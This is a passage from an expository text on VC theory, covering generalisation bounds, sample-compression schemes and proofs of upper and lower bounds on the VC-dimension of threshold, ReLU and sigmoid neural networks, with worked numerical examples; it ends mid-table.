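A more general bound covers every level of training error. Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, state it in a form due to Vapnik. Let $r$ be the training error and let

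$$E = \frac{4}{n}\left(d\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right).$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le r + \frac{E}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{4r}{E}}\right).$$

When $r = 0$, the right-hand side is $E$, which is of order $d/n$ up to a logarithmic factor. When $r$ is much larger than $E$, the excess over $r$ is close to $\sqrt{rE}$, which again shrinks only like the square root of $d/n$. The table gives the largest test error that each bound allows in the two worked cases.

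| Training error | VC bound, $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ | Sharper bound | VC bound, $d=785$, $n=60{,}000$ | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 3.6% | 79% | 32% |
| 5% | 32% | 11% | 84% | 41% |
| 20% | 47% | 31% | 99% | 65% |

Lee and Cherkassky argue that critics of VC theory often overlook this bound. They replace the constants 4 and 2 in $E$ with 3 and 1, which they think suit real data better. With those constants, the formula is better read as an estimate than as a guarantee for every source.

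### How many examples are enough

The bounds can be turned round to give the number of examples needed for a chosen accuracy. For $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$:

| Accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Gap at most $\varepsilon$ for every function | Test error at most $\varepsilon$ when training error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 90,000 | about 3,150 |
| 1% | about 13 million | about 42,000 |

In general, the number of training examples needed grows like $d/\varepsilon^2$. *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 5* (van Erven, 2026) gives a sufficient number of order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, and a finer analysis removes the factor $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If some function in the class makes no errors, the number needed grows like $d/\varepsilon$. Any learner that always returns a function with zero training error achieves this up to a logarithmic factor. In 2016, Steve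 Hanneke removed that factor with a learner that takes a majority vote among functions fitted to overlapping parts of the sample.

No learner can beat these rates on every source. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves this by taking $d$ inputs that the class shatters and constructing a difficult source on them.

For the case with a perfect function, suppose the source nearly always produces one of the $d$ inputs, and the other $d-1$ share a probability of $8\varepsilon$ equally. Coin tosses decide the correct labels, and some function in the class always matches them because the class shatters the set. Among $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ examples, only about $(d-1)/4$ fall on the rare inputs, so the learner usually misses at least half of them. The missed inputs have a total probability of at least $4\varepsilon$, and the learner can only guess their labels, so its average test error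 is at least $2\varepsilon$.

For the general case, suppose all $d$ inputs are equally likely but their labels are noisy. Each input has the label 1 with probability either $(1+\alpha)/2$ or $(1-\alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$ is a small number proportional to $\varepsilon$. Finding out which takes about $1/\alpha^2$ examples of that input, just as it takes many tosses to detect a slightly biased coin, so all $d$ inputs together require on the order of $d/\alpha^2$ examples. By the theorem, for any learner there is a source on which, with probability at least 1/64, its test error exceeds the best in the class by more than $\sqrt{d/(320n)}$.

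The upper and lower bounds on the number of examples grow in the same way, but their constants differ greatly. The lower bound shows that, for some source, 312 examples are too few for a learner to come within one percentage point of the best function in a class with $d = 10$. The VC bound guarantees this accuracy for a learner that minimises training error only from about 57 million examples, because the training errors of the chosen function and the best one may each be off by half a point. The theory is therefore more reliable for predicting that doubling $d$ roughly doubles the data needed than for setting the size of a particular data set.

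### Why finite VC-dimension is equivalent to learnability

Blumer and colleagues' theorem linking learnability to finite VC-dimension follows from these two kinds of bound. If $d$ is finite, the VC bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The bound does not depend on the distribution $D$, so the same number of examples is enough for every distribution. With enough examples, a learner that minimises training error therefore has a test error as close as desired to that of the best function in the class.

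If the VC-dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source, because for every $n$ the class shatters some set of $2n$ inputs. Seldin's textbook gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day of the month. There are $2n$ students, the learner sees $n$ examples, and its class contains every possible rule. It can fit all the examples but has no information about the students it has not seen, who make up at least half, so its average test error is at least 1/4. A larger sample would help with these students, but the learner would then fail on some larger group.

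A class with infinite VC-dimension can still do well on particular sources. If a source only produces the same hundred inputs and always gives each the same label, the learner that memorises its examples predicts perfectly once it has seen all hundred. An infinite VC-dimension rules out a guarantee that holds for all sources with a fixed number of examples.

Even a guarantee that holds for every data source no longer applies if the source changes after training. In a textbook, Seldin warns that a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may do much worse on tweets.

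### Average learning curves and the worst case

A learning curve shows how test error falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows. In *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992), David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro compared measured learning curves with the worst-case bound, which falls like $d/n$ up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the VC-dimension. They trained small networks on simple functions that the networks could represent exactly, such as whether most of the inputs are on, and measured the average test error for samples of different sizes.

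How closely the worst-case bound matched the average error in ordinary training runs depended on the task. For some functions of binary inputs, the error fell exponentially with the number of examples $n$, far faster than the bound. For functions of real-valued inputs, it fell like $1/n$, with a constant close to the one in the bound.

Thresholds on a line, with VC-dimension 1, can show both kinds of curve. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the correct threshold is 0.5, and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the nearest examples on either side. Its average error is about $1/(2n)$, or 0.5% after 100 examples. Now suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the correct label changes between 5 and 6. Once the sample contains both a 5 and a 6, the learner makes no more mistakes. The probability that one of them is missing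 after $n$ examples is at most $2 \times 0.9^n$, which is about 0.005% for $n = 100$.

The difference arises because the worst-case bound lets the source change with $n$, while an experiment keeps it fixed as the sample grows. For any sample size, some distribution of inputs makes the test error especially sensitive to the remaining uncertainty about the threshold. The bound also has to cover the unluckiest samples and the worst function that fits them, while an experiment averages over samples and uses the function that training finds.

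Statistical physicists had suggested that exponential curves would appear if no function in the class had a test error just above zero. Cohn and Tesauro found no evidence of such a gap in their exponential cases. Later theory has studied learning curves for a fixed source directly. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* proves that when some function in the class is perfect, learners that minimise training error can have only four rates: exponential, $1/n$, $(\ln n)/n$ and arbitrarily slow. The class determines which rate applies.

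### Summarising a sample by a few examples

We can also get a guarantee on test error by counting how many of the examples a learner needs. Blumer and colleagues' rectangle learner needs at most four, one for each side of the rectangle it returns. From those examples alone, we could recover a function that labels the whole sample correctly.

A sample compression scheme does this for a whole class. A compressor takes any sample that some function in the class labels correctly. It keeps at most $k$ of the examples, where $k$ does not depend on the sample size, and may add a short string of bits. A reconstructor must use only these to return a function that is correct on every example in the original sample.

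Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986 and proved that such a scheme guarantees a low test error. Once the positions of the kept examples in the sample are fixed, the other examples have no influence on the reconstructed function, so they are a fair test of it. There are at least $n-k$ of them, and if the function's test error is above $\varepsilon$, it gets them all right with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon(n-k)}$. We then add up this bound over all the ways to choose at most $k$ positions. For rectangles in the plane, with $k = 4$ and $n = 1{,}000$, there are about 42 billion choices. The bound on the test error grows only with the logarithm of this number, which is about 24.5, so the test error is below 2.8% with probability at least 95%.

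Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether, conversely, every class with finite VC-dimension has a compression scheme whose size depends only on $d$. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that $O(d)$ examples, at most a constant times $d$, are always enough. Researchers found schemes of that size for half-spaces and several other families. Early schemes for arbitrary classes kept a number of examples that grew with the logarithm of the sample size. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff removed this dependence in 2016, but their scheme could need a number of examples exponential in $d$.

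Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (November 2026) that every class of VC-dimension $d$ has a compression scheme using $O(d^2\log^2 d)$ examples and $O(d\log^2 d)$ extra bits. This settles the weaker form of the conjecture, that a size polynomial in $d$ is enough. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints about the approach, at a cost of about \$344. Its first scheme had size of order $d^{16}$, ignoring logarithms, and the system reduced this in several steps. The human authors then simplified the proof and related it to earlier work.

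The reconstructed function is a weighted vote among candidate functions from the class. Most of the kept examples serve only to specify these candidates, which requires their inputs but not their labels. The compressor and reconstructor use the same ordering of the class, fixed in advance. The kept inputs divide the class into cells, where two functions are in the same cell if they label these inputs alike. The first function in each cell becomes a candidate. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, $k$ inputs create at most $(k+1)^d$ cells, so there are at most $(k+1)^d$ candidates.

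A further $O(d\log d)$ labelled examples determine the weights. The compressor repeatedly finds the example on which the current weighted vote does worst, and shifts weight towards the candidates that classify it correctly. It keeps these examples so that the reconstructor can repeat the steps. The final vote is correct on the whole sample.

This works only if some weighting of the candidates has a low error on every example, and the hardest part of the proof is choosing inputs that make this true. The proof adds inputs in rounds and tracks the entropy of a probability distribution over the class, which measures how evenly the distribution is spread across the cells. Each round that does not produce such inputs adds $O(d\log d)$ inputs and raises the entropy by at least a fixed amount. The entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of cells, which is small by the Sauer-Shelah lemma, so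 there are only $O(d\log d)$ rounds and $O(d^2\log^2 d)$ inputs in total.

The result is about what is possible in principle. For $d = 1$, the constants in the proof allow the scheme to keep about two billion inputs, although for thresholds keeping the smallest input labelled 1 is enough. The theorem puts no limit on computing time. It also does not reduce the number of training examples a learner needs, since a scheme of size about $d^2$ gives a guarantee of order $d^2/\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors, which is weaker than the $d/\varepsilon$ already known.

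The vote may not be a function in the class. Chernikov (2026) proves in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that a scheme can always return a member of the class, but the scheme's size is exponential in $d$.

The original conjecture that $O(d)$ examples suffice remains open. Some classes need at least $d$ examples, and according to Cai and colleagues, no class of yes/no functions is known to need more. When there are infinitely many possible labels, uniform convergence can fail even for learnable classes, and some learnable classes have no compression scheme of bounded size.

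## Bounding the VC-dimension of a neural network from above and below

A short argument about a few points gives the exact VC-dimension of half-planes and rectangles. No such argument is known for neural networks in general, so theorists prove bounds instead. They get an upper bound by counting the labellings a network can produce, and a lower bound by constructing weights that shatter a large set.

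We can apply most of the bounds to the same example network, which takes a 784-pixel MNIST image as input and has 100 hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit has 784 weights and a bias, and the output unit has 100 weights and a bias. The network therefore has $W = 78{,}500 + 101 = 78{,}601$ parameters, $U = 101$ units and $L = 2$ layers.

### Threshold networks

A single threshold unit computes a half-space, and its VC-dimension equals its number of weights, including the bias. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) bound the growth function of a whole network by the product of the growth functions of its units.

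Fix $m$ inputs, and number the units so that each one receives signals only from the network's inputs and from earlier units. The first unit can label the $m$ inputs in at most $\Pi_1(m)$ ways. Once we choose one of these labellings, we know what the first unit passes on for every input. The second unit then faces $m$ fixed lists of numbers, which it can label in at most $\Pi_2(m)$ ways. Continuing to the output unit gives

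$$\Pi_H(m) \le \Pi_1(m)\,\Pi_2(m)\cdots\Pi_U(m).$$

If unit $i$ has $w_i$ weights, the Sauer-Shelah lemma limits its factor to $(em/w_i)^{w_i}$. For a given total $W$, the product of these factors is largest when every unit has the same number of weights, $W/U$. Hence

$$\Pi_H(m) \le \left(\frac{eUm}{W}\right)^W.$$

Now set $m = 2W\log_2(eU)$. The right-hand side becomes $(2eU\log_2(eU))^W$, while the number of all possible labellings is $2^m = (eU)^{2W}$. With two or more units, $2\log_2(eU)$ is smaller than $eU$, so the network misses some labelling of any $m$ inputs. Its VC-dimension is therefore at most

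$$2W\log_2(eU).$$

For the example network with threshold units, $\log_2(eU)$ is about 8.1 and the bound is about 1.27 million. If we avoid the simplifications by keeping the actual number of weights in each unit and solving the inequality numerically, the bound drops to about 914,000.

Baum and Haussler also give a lower bound for networks with one hidden layer, based on an earlier construction by Baum. We place 78,400 points in 784 dimensions so that no 785 lie on one hyperplane. In any labelling, one label occurs at most 39,200 times. We divide the points with this label into 50 groups of at most 784. For each group there is a hyperplane that passes through its points and no others. Two hidden units with boundaries just on either side of this hyperplane isolate the group, so 100 units are enough for all 50 groups. The output unit adds the results, and reversing its signs swaps the labels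 if necessary. The VC-dimension of the threshold network is therefore between 78,400 and about 914,000.

The lower bound already exceeds the 60,000 training images in MNIST, which makes the VC bound on test error vacuous for this network. Baum and Haussler prove that a threshold network very probably has a test error below $\varepsilon$ if it fits a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of at least $(32W/\varepsilon)\ln(32U/\varepsilon)$ training examples. For 10% error in the example network, that is about 261 million examples. They thought their constants were far too large, and cited the engineer Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb that $W/\varepsilon$ examples are enough, or about 786,000 here.

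The upper bounds also apply to networks in which training sets most weights to zero. The proof multiplies the number of labellings by the number of ways to choose which connections to keep. If the example network may keep any 5,000 of its 78,500 connections, its VC-dimension is at most about 249,000. Not knowing in advance which connections will remain raises the bound by only a logarithmic factor.

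### More than the sum of the units

The VC-dimensions of the units in a threshold network add up to $W$. Many researchers conjectured that the VC-dimension of the whole network is at most a constant times $W$, which would make the logarithm in Baum and Haussler's bound unnecessary. Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, disproved this with networks that have two hidden layers and a VC-dimension of order $W\log W$.

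The argument uses a table with $q$ rows and $q$ columns, where $q$ is a power of two and each cell holds $\log_2 q$ binary digits. An input specifies a row, a column and a digit position, and its label is the digit there. There are $q^2\log_2 q$ such inputs, and filling in the table in every possible way gives every labelling of them.

A whole number from 1 to $q$ can encode the content of one cell, so $q^2$ weights could hold the table, but it is hard to get threshold units to read out a single digit. Maass first considers tables with no repeated value in any column. For each value and each column, one weight records the row where the value occurs. Two threshold units per value then compare this weight with the row in the input, and both give 1 only if the two are equal. This happens for exactly one value, and the fixed connections to the next layer supply its digits. Any other table is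 a combination of four tables of this kind, two for the upper half of the rows and two for the lower half. A digit is 1 exactly when the corresponding digits in the two tables for its half differ.

The network has at most $17q^2$ connections, and $\log_2 q$ eventually exceeds any constant, so no bound proportional to $W$ can hold for all networks. However, the construction does not shatter more inputs than it has weights until $q = 2^{17}$, when it has about 275 billion weights. The theorem establishes how the VC-dimension can grow, but not that threshold networks of ordinary size have a VC-dimension above $W$.

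### ReLU networks

A ReLU unit outputs a real number, so knowing which inputs switch it on does not tell us what later units receive, and multiplying growth functions no longer works. Bartlett and colleagues instead fix the $m$ inputs and treat the $W$ weights as variables, so each setting of the weights is a point in a $W$-dimensional space.

A small network without biases shows what happens there. Let its output be $w_3\max\{0, w_1x\} + w_4\max\{0, w_2x\}$, and fix the input $x = 1$. The signs of $w_1$ and $w_2$ divide weight space into four regions:

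| Region | Output at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|
| $w_1 \le 0$, $w_2 \le 0$ | $0$ |
| $w_1 > 0$, $w_2 \le 0$ | $w_1w_3$ |
| $w_1 \le 0$, $w_2 > 0$ | $w_2w_4$ |
| $w_1 > 0$, $w_2 > 0$ | $w_1w_3 + w_2w_4$ |

Within each region, the output is a polynomial in the weights. The label depends only on the polynomial's sign, so the problem becomes counting the combinations of signs that a collection of polynomials can take.

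Hugh Warren proved a bound on this number in 1968. In a slightly improved form, Warren's lemma states that $m$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $v$ variables, with $v \le m$, produce at most

$$2\left(\frac{2emD}{v}\right)^v$$

different patterns of signs. With a single variable this is easy to check. Each polynomial that is not always zero has at most $D$ roots, so together the polynomials have at most $mD$ roots, which cut the line into at most $mD+1$ intervals. No sign changes inside an interval. Even if every root adds a pattern of its own, there are at most $2mD+1$ patterns, compared with $2^m$ conceivable ones.

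The proof for a ReLU network applies the lemma once per layer. In the first layer, the weighted sum of each unit at each input is a polynomial of degree 1 in the weights. We cut weight space into regions where none of these sums changes sign. Inside a region, every first-layer unit passes on either zero or its weighted sum, for all $m$ inputs. The second layer multiplies these results by new weights, so its sums are polynomials of degree at most 2. We cut each region again according to their signs, and continue to the output, where the degree is at most $L$. If layer $i$ has $k_i$ units, and $W_i$ is the number of weights in layers 1 to $i$ together, then

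$$\Pi_H(m) \le \prod_{i=1}^{L} 2\left(\frac{2em\,i\,k_i}{W_i}\right)^{W_i}.$$

Finding where this falls below $2^m$ gives

$$\text{VC-dimension} \le L + \Bigl(\sum_i W_i\Bigr)\log_2\bigl(4eR\log_2(2eR)\bigr), \qquad R = \sum_i i\,k_i.$$

In the example, $W_1 = 78{,}500$ and $W_2 = 78{,}601$, which add up to 157,101, and $R = 100 + 2 = 102$. The bound is about 2.09 million. Solving the product inequality numerically lowers it to about 1.68 million.

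The construction with slices also works for ReLUs. Three ReLUs can produce a narrow bump that is positive on a hyperplane and zero a short distance away on either side. The 100 hidden units are enough for 33 bumps, so the network can shatter a set of $2 \times 33 \times 784 = 51{,}744$ points. Its VC-dimension is between this number and 1.68 million.

### Effective depth

The sum of the $W_i$ counts a weight once for its own layer and once for every later layer. In a ten-layer network, a weight in the first layer counts ten times and a weight in the last layer counts once. Bartlett and colleagues define the effective depth as the average count,

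$$\bar L = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{L} W_i.$$

The quantity $\bar L$ always lies between 1 and $L$. The VC-dimension of a ReLU network is at most of order $\bar L\,W\log U$, and therefore at most of order $WL\log W$.

For instance, a three-layer network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output has nearly all its weights in the first layer, and its effective depth is 2.99. A three-layer network with 10 inputs, a first hidden layer of 10 units, a second of 1,000 and one output has most of its weights in the second layer, and its effective depth is 1.93. The bound thus allows weights near the input to add more to the VC-dimension. Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound, described below, also uses a network with most of its weights near the input.

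The same proof covers threshold units. Their outputs are constant within a region, so the sums in the next layer depend only on that layer's weights. Each weight therefore counts once, which makes the effective depth 1. For the example, the bound is then about 1.04 million, slightly better than $2W\log_2(eU)$. If the activation function has curved polynomial pieces, the degree can grow exponentially with the number of layers. By Warren's lemma, this growth adds a term of order $WL^2$ to the bound.

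Bartlett and colleagues prove a second upper bound, of order $WU$, by writing the label as a logical combination of polynomial inequalities, with one set for each possible on/off state of the units. The number of inequalities grows exponentially with $U$, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. For the example network, this bound is about 27 million, far looser than 2.09 million. It is better only for extremely narrow networks, which have almost as many layers as units.

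### Bit extraction

The upper bound for ReLU networks grows with depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that the VC-dimension itself can also grow with depth, using a technique called bit extraction. One weight stores many labels as its binary digits, and later layers read out the digit that corresponds to the input. The construction uses $n$ such weights with $m$ digits each.

Take $n = 2$ and $m = 3$. An input has two parts. The first is $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ and selects a stored number, and the second has a single 1 among three positions and selects a digit. This makes six inputs. Suppose the desired labels are 1, 0, 1 for the first number and 0, 1, 1 for the second. We set

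$$a_1 = 0.101_2 = \tfrac58, \qquad a_2 = 0.011_2 = \tfrac38.$$

The first unit multiplies the first part of the input by the weights $(a_1, a_2)$, and so passes on $5/8$ or $3/8$. The following layers read the digits one at a time. The leading digit is 1 exactly when the number is at least $1/2$. A ReLU network cannot compute a sudden jump, but the numbers here are all multiples of $1/8$, so it is enough to rise steeply between $3/8$ and $1/2$:

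$$\text{digit} = \max\{0, 8x-3\} - \max\{0, 8x-4\}.$$

For $x = 5/8$ this is $2 - 1 = 1$. Doubling the number and subtracting the digit leaves $1/4$, whose leading digit is 0. Repeating the step leaves $1/2$, whose leading digit is 1. The network now has the digits 1, 0, 1. To select one of them, it computes $\max\{0, s + t - 1\}$ for each position, where $t$ is the digit and $s$ is the corresponding entry in the second part of the input. This is 1 only if $s$ and $t$ are both 1, and the sum over the three positions is the label.

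Only $a_1$ and $a_2$ change from one labelling to another. Each can take eight values, which gives all $8 \times 8 = 64$ labellings of the six inputs. In general, the network shatters $nm$ inputs with $n$ stored weights and a number of fixed weights that grows in proportion to $m$. By Bartlett and colleagues' count, a network that stores 10,000 numbers of 100 digits each needs 13,202 weights and 503 layers. It shatters a million inputs, or about 76 per weight.

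Their refinement is to read several digits at once. To read $r$ digits, the network divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^r$ equal parts and finds the part that contains the number, using $2^r$ small subnetworks side by side. This takes five layers whatever $r$ is. Reading five digits at a time cuts the network above to 103 layers and raises the number of weights to 20,882. With the best choice of $r$, the VC-dimension is at least of order

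$$WL\log(W/L).$$

Earlier constructions had given lower bounds of order $WL$ and $W\log W$ separately. The new lower bound matches the upper bound of order $WL\log W$ unless the number of layers is almost as large as the number of weights. It remains the standard result, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) uses it for the ReLU layers inside a transformer. But it only guarantees that some network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers has a VC-dimension this large. Other networks of the same size can have a much smaller VC-dimension.

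### Why computing "mod 2" limits the technique

The last digit of an $m$-digit binary number is the number's value mod 2, so it changes $2^m - 1$ times as the number increases from 0 to $2^m - 1$.

A ReLU network with a single number as its input computes a function whose graph consists of straight pieces. Each piece can cross the level $1/2$ at most once, so the network needs about $2^m$ pieces to get every answer right. Each further layer can multiply the number of pieces, but only by a limited factor. Bartlett and colleagues show that the digits satisfy

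$$m \le L\log_2(26\,W/L).$$

With 1,000 weights and 10 layers, for example, a network can read at most 113 digits of each stored number. It stores at most $W$ numbers, so bit extraction cannot shatter more than order $WL\log(W/L)$ inputs. This limit matters little for ReLU networks, because their upper bound is already close to it. For activation functions with curved pieces, the upper bound is of order $WL^2 + WL\log W$, which leaves a gap. Raising the lower bound to close that gap would take a different technique.

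### From one convenient set to every well-separated set

The bit extraction described so far shatters a specially chosen set of inputs. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) extends the technique to any $N$ points that are not too close together. The network first projects the points onto a line and scales them so that neighbours are at least 2 apart, then divides them into about $\sqrt{N}$ groups. For each group, one weight stores the rounded positions of all its points and another stores their labels. The remaining layers compare the input with the stored positions and output the label of the one that matches.

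Fitting every well-separated set of $N$ points takes about $\sqrt{N}$ weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, in a network only 12 units wide. Because the $WU$ bound is at most of order $W^2$, shattering even a single set of $N$ points takes at least that many. Up to logarithmic factors, fitting every well-separated set therefore takes no more weights than shattering one set. Many more are needed without the separation. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network with a standard activation function needs a number of weights proportional to $N$ to shatter every set of $N$ points.

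Wider, shallower networks can fit the same number of points. In *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, Yang and Yang (2026) construct networks whose width times depth is about $\sqrt{N}$, again up to logarithms, when the distances between points shrink no faster than a power of $N$. The number of weights is roughly the width squared times the depth, which is about $\sqrt{N}$ times the width, so narrow, deep networks need the fewest weights.

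### Weights of finite precision

All of these savings rely on weights with many digits. If a computer stores each weight in $b$ bits and the wiring of the network is fixed, there are at most $2^{bW}$ settings of the weights and at most as many functions. The $\log_2|H|$ limit for finite classes then gives

$$\text{VC-dimension} \le bW.$$

This holds for any activation function and any number of layers, even if the computer rounds intermediate results, as long as it always rounds them the same way. The table shows the cap for the example network and for the bit-extraction network that shatters a million inputs when precision is unlimited.

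| Bits per weight | Example network, $W = 78{,}601$ | Bit-extraction network, $W = 13{,}202$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 314,404 | 52,808 |
| 8 | 628,808 | 105,616 |
| 16 | 1,257,616 | 211,232 |
| 32 | 2,515,232 | 422,464 |
| 64 | 5,030,464 | 844,928 |

With 8-bit weights, the example network has a VC-dimension of at most 628,808, well below both the threshold bound and the ReLU bound. With 32-bit weights, this limit is higher than the ReLU bound of 2.09 million, so it doesn't improve on that bound. The bit-extraction network cannot shatter its million inputs even with 64-bit weights.

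At a fixed precision, then, the VC-dimension grows at most in proportion to $W$, however many layers the network has. For the VC-dimension to reach the order $WL\log(W/L)$, the weights must average at least about $L\log(W/L)$ bits. Vardi and colleagues show that with $B$ bits per weight, about $N/B$ weights are necessary and sufficient to fit $N$ well-separated points, up to logarithmic factors and for $B$ up to about $\sqrt{N}$.

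Maass's threshold networks need far less precision. Their weights are whole numbers between 1 and a power of $q$, so each takes a number of bits proportional to $\log q$. Threshold networks can therefore achieve the extra factor $\log W$ in their VC-dimension with ordinary computer arithmetic, while ReLU networks need precision that grows with depth to achieve the extra factor $L$.

### Sigmoid and exponential units

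The sigmoid is a smooth curve with no straight or polynomial pieces, and Warren's lemma does not apply to it directly. In 1993 Angus Macintyre and Sontag proved that sigmoid networks have finite VC-dimension, using a deep result from mathematical logic, but their proof gave no usable number. Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, found the first polynomial bound, of order

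$$(WU)^2.$$

Since $U$ is at most $W$, this is at most of order $W^4$.

Their proof again takes place in weight space. Suppose the network shatters $V$ inputs. For each input, the weights at which the output is exactly zero normally form a surface in weight space. To get from one labelling to another, we have to cross at least one of these surfaces, so together they cut weight space into at least $2^V$ regions. Warren had shown how to limit the number of regions by counting the separate pieces in which the surfaces intersect. Only intersections of at most $W$ surfaces matter, because in a $W$-dimensional space more than $W$ surfaces generally have no point in common. (The full proof shifts the surfaces slightly to make sure of this.)

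Karpinski and Macintyre count these pieces using Askold Khovanskii's theorem on systems of equations built from polynomials and $q$ exponentials of linear expressions. By the theorem, the number of separate pieces in the solution set is at most $2^{q(q-1)/2}$ times factors that matter less here.

In a sigmoid network the exponentials are nested, because the output of one sigmoid feeds into the next. The proof removes the nesting by introducing two new variables for each unit and each input, the weighted sum $z$ and the output $s$, linked by the equation

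$$s\,(1 + e^{-z}) = 1.$$

Each exponential now contains a single variable. With up to $W$ inputs at a time and $U$ units, there are about $WU$ exponentials, so Khovanskii's bound is roughly $2^{(WU)^2/2}$. The VC-dimension is at most about twice the logarithm of this number, or $(WU)^2$.

For the example network with sigmoid units, the bound is about 63 trillion, 30 million times the ReLU bound, but the difference may come more from the proof than from the networks. Karpinski and Macintyre expected a variant of their method to lower the exponent. In November 2025, Huang and Li still listed a bound of this order as the general one for sigmoid networks. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to transformers and derives a limit on how far into the binary digits of an input number a transformer can read.

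### Networks built from tame operations

An activation function can look much like a sigmoid and still give a network infinite VC-dimension. Sontag showed in 1992 that this can happen even if the function is smooth and always increasing. The infinite VC-dimension comes from endless oscillations hidden in the function, which, like those of the sine class, let a single parameter encode arbitrarily many labels.

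Logicians have a precise notion of functions without such oscillations, called o-minimality. It starts from a collection of "definable" sets, which includes every set described by polynomial equations and inequalities. Unions, intersections and complements of definable sets are also definable, and so are their projections onto fewer dimensions. The collection is o-minimal if every definable subset of the real line consists of finitely many points and intervals. A function is definable if its graph is a definable set.

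Polynomials, ReLUs and thresholds are definable in this sense, and some o-minimal collections also include the exponential function and therefore the sigmoid. The sine function on the whole line cannot belong to any o-minimal collection because it has infinitely many isolated zeros, but its restriction to a bounded interval can.

Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity*, prove that any fixed feedforward architecture built from definable operations has finite VC-dimension, even if its weights can be arbitrarily large. The theorem covers convolution, pooling, normalisation and attention as well as the usual activation functions, so researchers no longer need to prove finiteness separately for each new combination of these parts.

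The proof first shows that the network is definable, jointly in its inputs and weights, because compositions of definable functions are definable. It then uses a known result that definable families cannot shatter arbitrarily large sets. For a network with one adjustable weight, this follows from counting labellings. For each input, the values of the weight that give the label 1 form finitely many points and intervals, and o-minimality provides a single limit $K$ on their number that holds for all inputs. So $m$ inputs produce at most $2Km$ endpoints on the line of weights. The labelling is constant on each of the open intervals they separate, so there are at most $4Km + 1$ labellings, counting those at the endpoints, which is fewer than $2^m$ for large $m$. In the sine class, by contrast, the values of $a$ for which $\sin(ax)$ is positive form infinitely many intervals, so no such $K$ exists.

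The theorem applies to one architecture at a time, with a fixed input size, width, depth and sequence length, so it covers a recurrent network only for a fixed number of steps. It does not give the amount of data required, because that depends on a constant that differs between architectures and that the proof does not calculate. For the example network with sigmoid units, it confirms that the VC-dimension is finite but does not improve on the bound of 63 trillion. It also does not show that training will find a good function.

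Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finiteness of the VC-dimension is "too coarse to distinguish standard feedforward architectures". They recommend choosing between architectures by how well their built-in assumptions and symmetries suit the problem, how they scale and how easily they train. Their conclusion is fair, since nearly every architecture in use has finite VC-dimension. But the size of the VC-dimension can still distinguish architectures, because for ReLU networks it can grow with depth even when the number of weights stays the same.

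## Comparing feedforward networks by depth, activation function and weight sharing

We can use bounds on the VC-dimension to show that one architecture produces more labellings than another. We first decide what the two architectures must have in common, such as the number of weights, units or layers. We then look for a lower bound on one VC-dimension that exceeds an upper bound on the other.

Upper bounds alone don't show which of two networks has the higher VC-dimension. The example network's upper bound is 63 trillion with sigmoids and 2.09 million with ReLUs, but its VC-dimension could still be higher with ReLUs.

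Huang and Li point out that the usual lower bounds hold only for some network of a given size, so we can use them to compare the best network of one kind with the best of another. To rank two particular architectures, we need a lower bound that holds for the one we expect to have the higher VC-dimension.

### Depth and unknown constants

The bit-extraction network with 13,202 weights and 503 layers shatters a million inputs. The upper bound for ReLU networks limits the VC-dimension of any two-layer network with as many weights to about 512,000, so the deep network's is higher. This ranking assumes weights of unlimited precision. With 32-bit weights, the deep network's VC-dimension is at most 422,464, and these bounds no longer show which network has the higher VC-dimension.

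Other rankings fail because the formulas leave out constants. For example, the formulas can't establish whether ReLU networks with a million weights have a higher VC-dimension than threshold networks with a million weights. With 8 layers, the formula $WL\log_2(W/L)$ for ReLUs gives 135 million, and $W\log_2 W$ for thresholds gives 20 million, but the missing constants could reverse that order.

Bartlett and colleagues also give versions of both bounds with explicit constants. Each threshold unit has at least one connection and a bias, so a network with a million weights has at most 500,000 units, and the upper bound on its VC-dimension is 26.8 million at any ordinary depth. For ReLU networks, the table shows the best lower bound from their construction at each of three depths.

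| Layers | ReLU formula without constants | Proven for some ReLU network | Upper bound for threshold networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 135 million | 10.9 million | 26.8 million |
| 13 | 211 million | 20.0 million | 26.8 million |
| 18 | 284 million | 28.5 million | 26.8 million |

These bounds prove the ranking only for networks with at least 18 layers. They don't settle it for shallower networks, because the best ReLU network may well shatter more inputs than this construction does.

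### The known bounds by activation function

The table gives the order of the largest VC-dimension among networks with $W$ weights, $U$ units and $L$ layers.

| Activation function | At least of order | At most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $W\log W$ (from three layers) | $W\log W$ |
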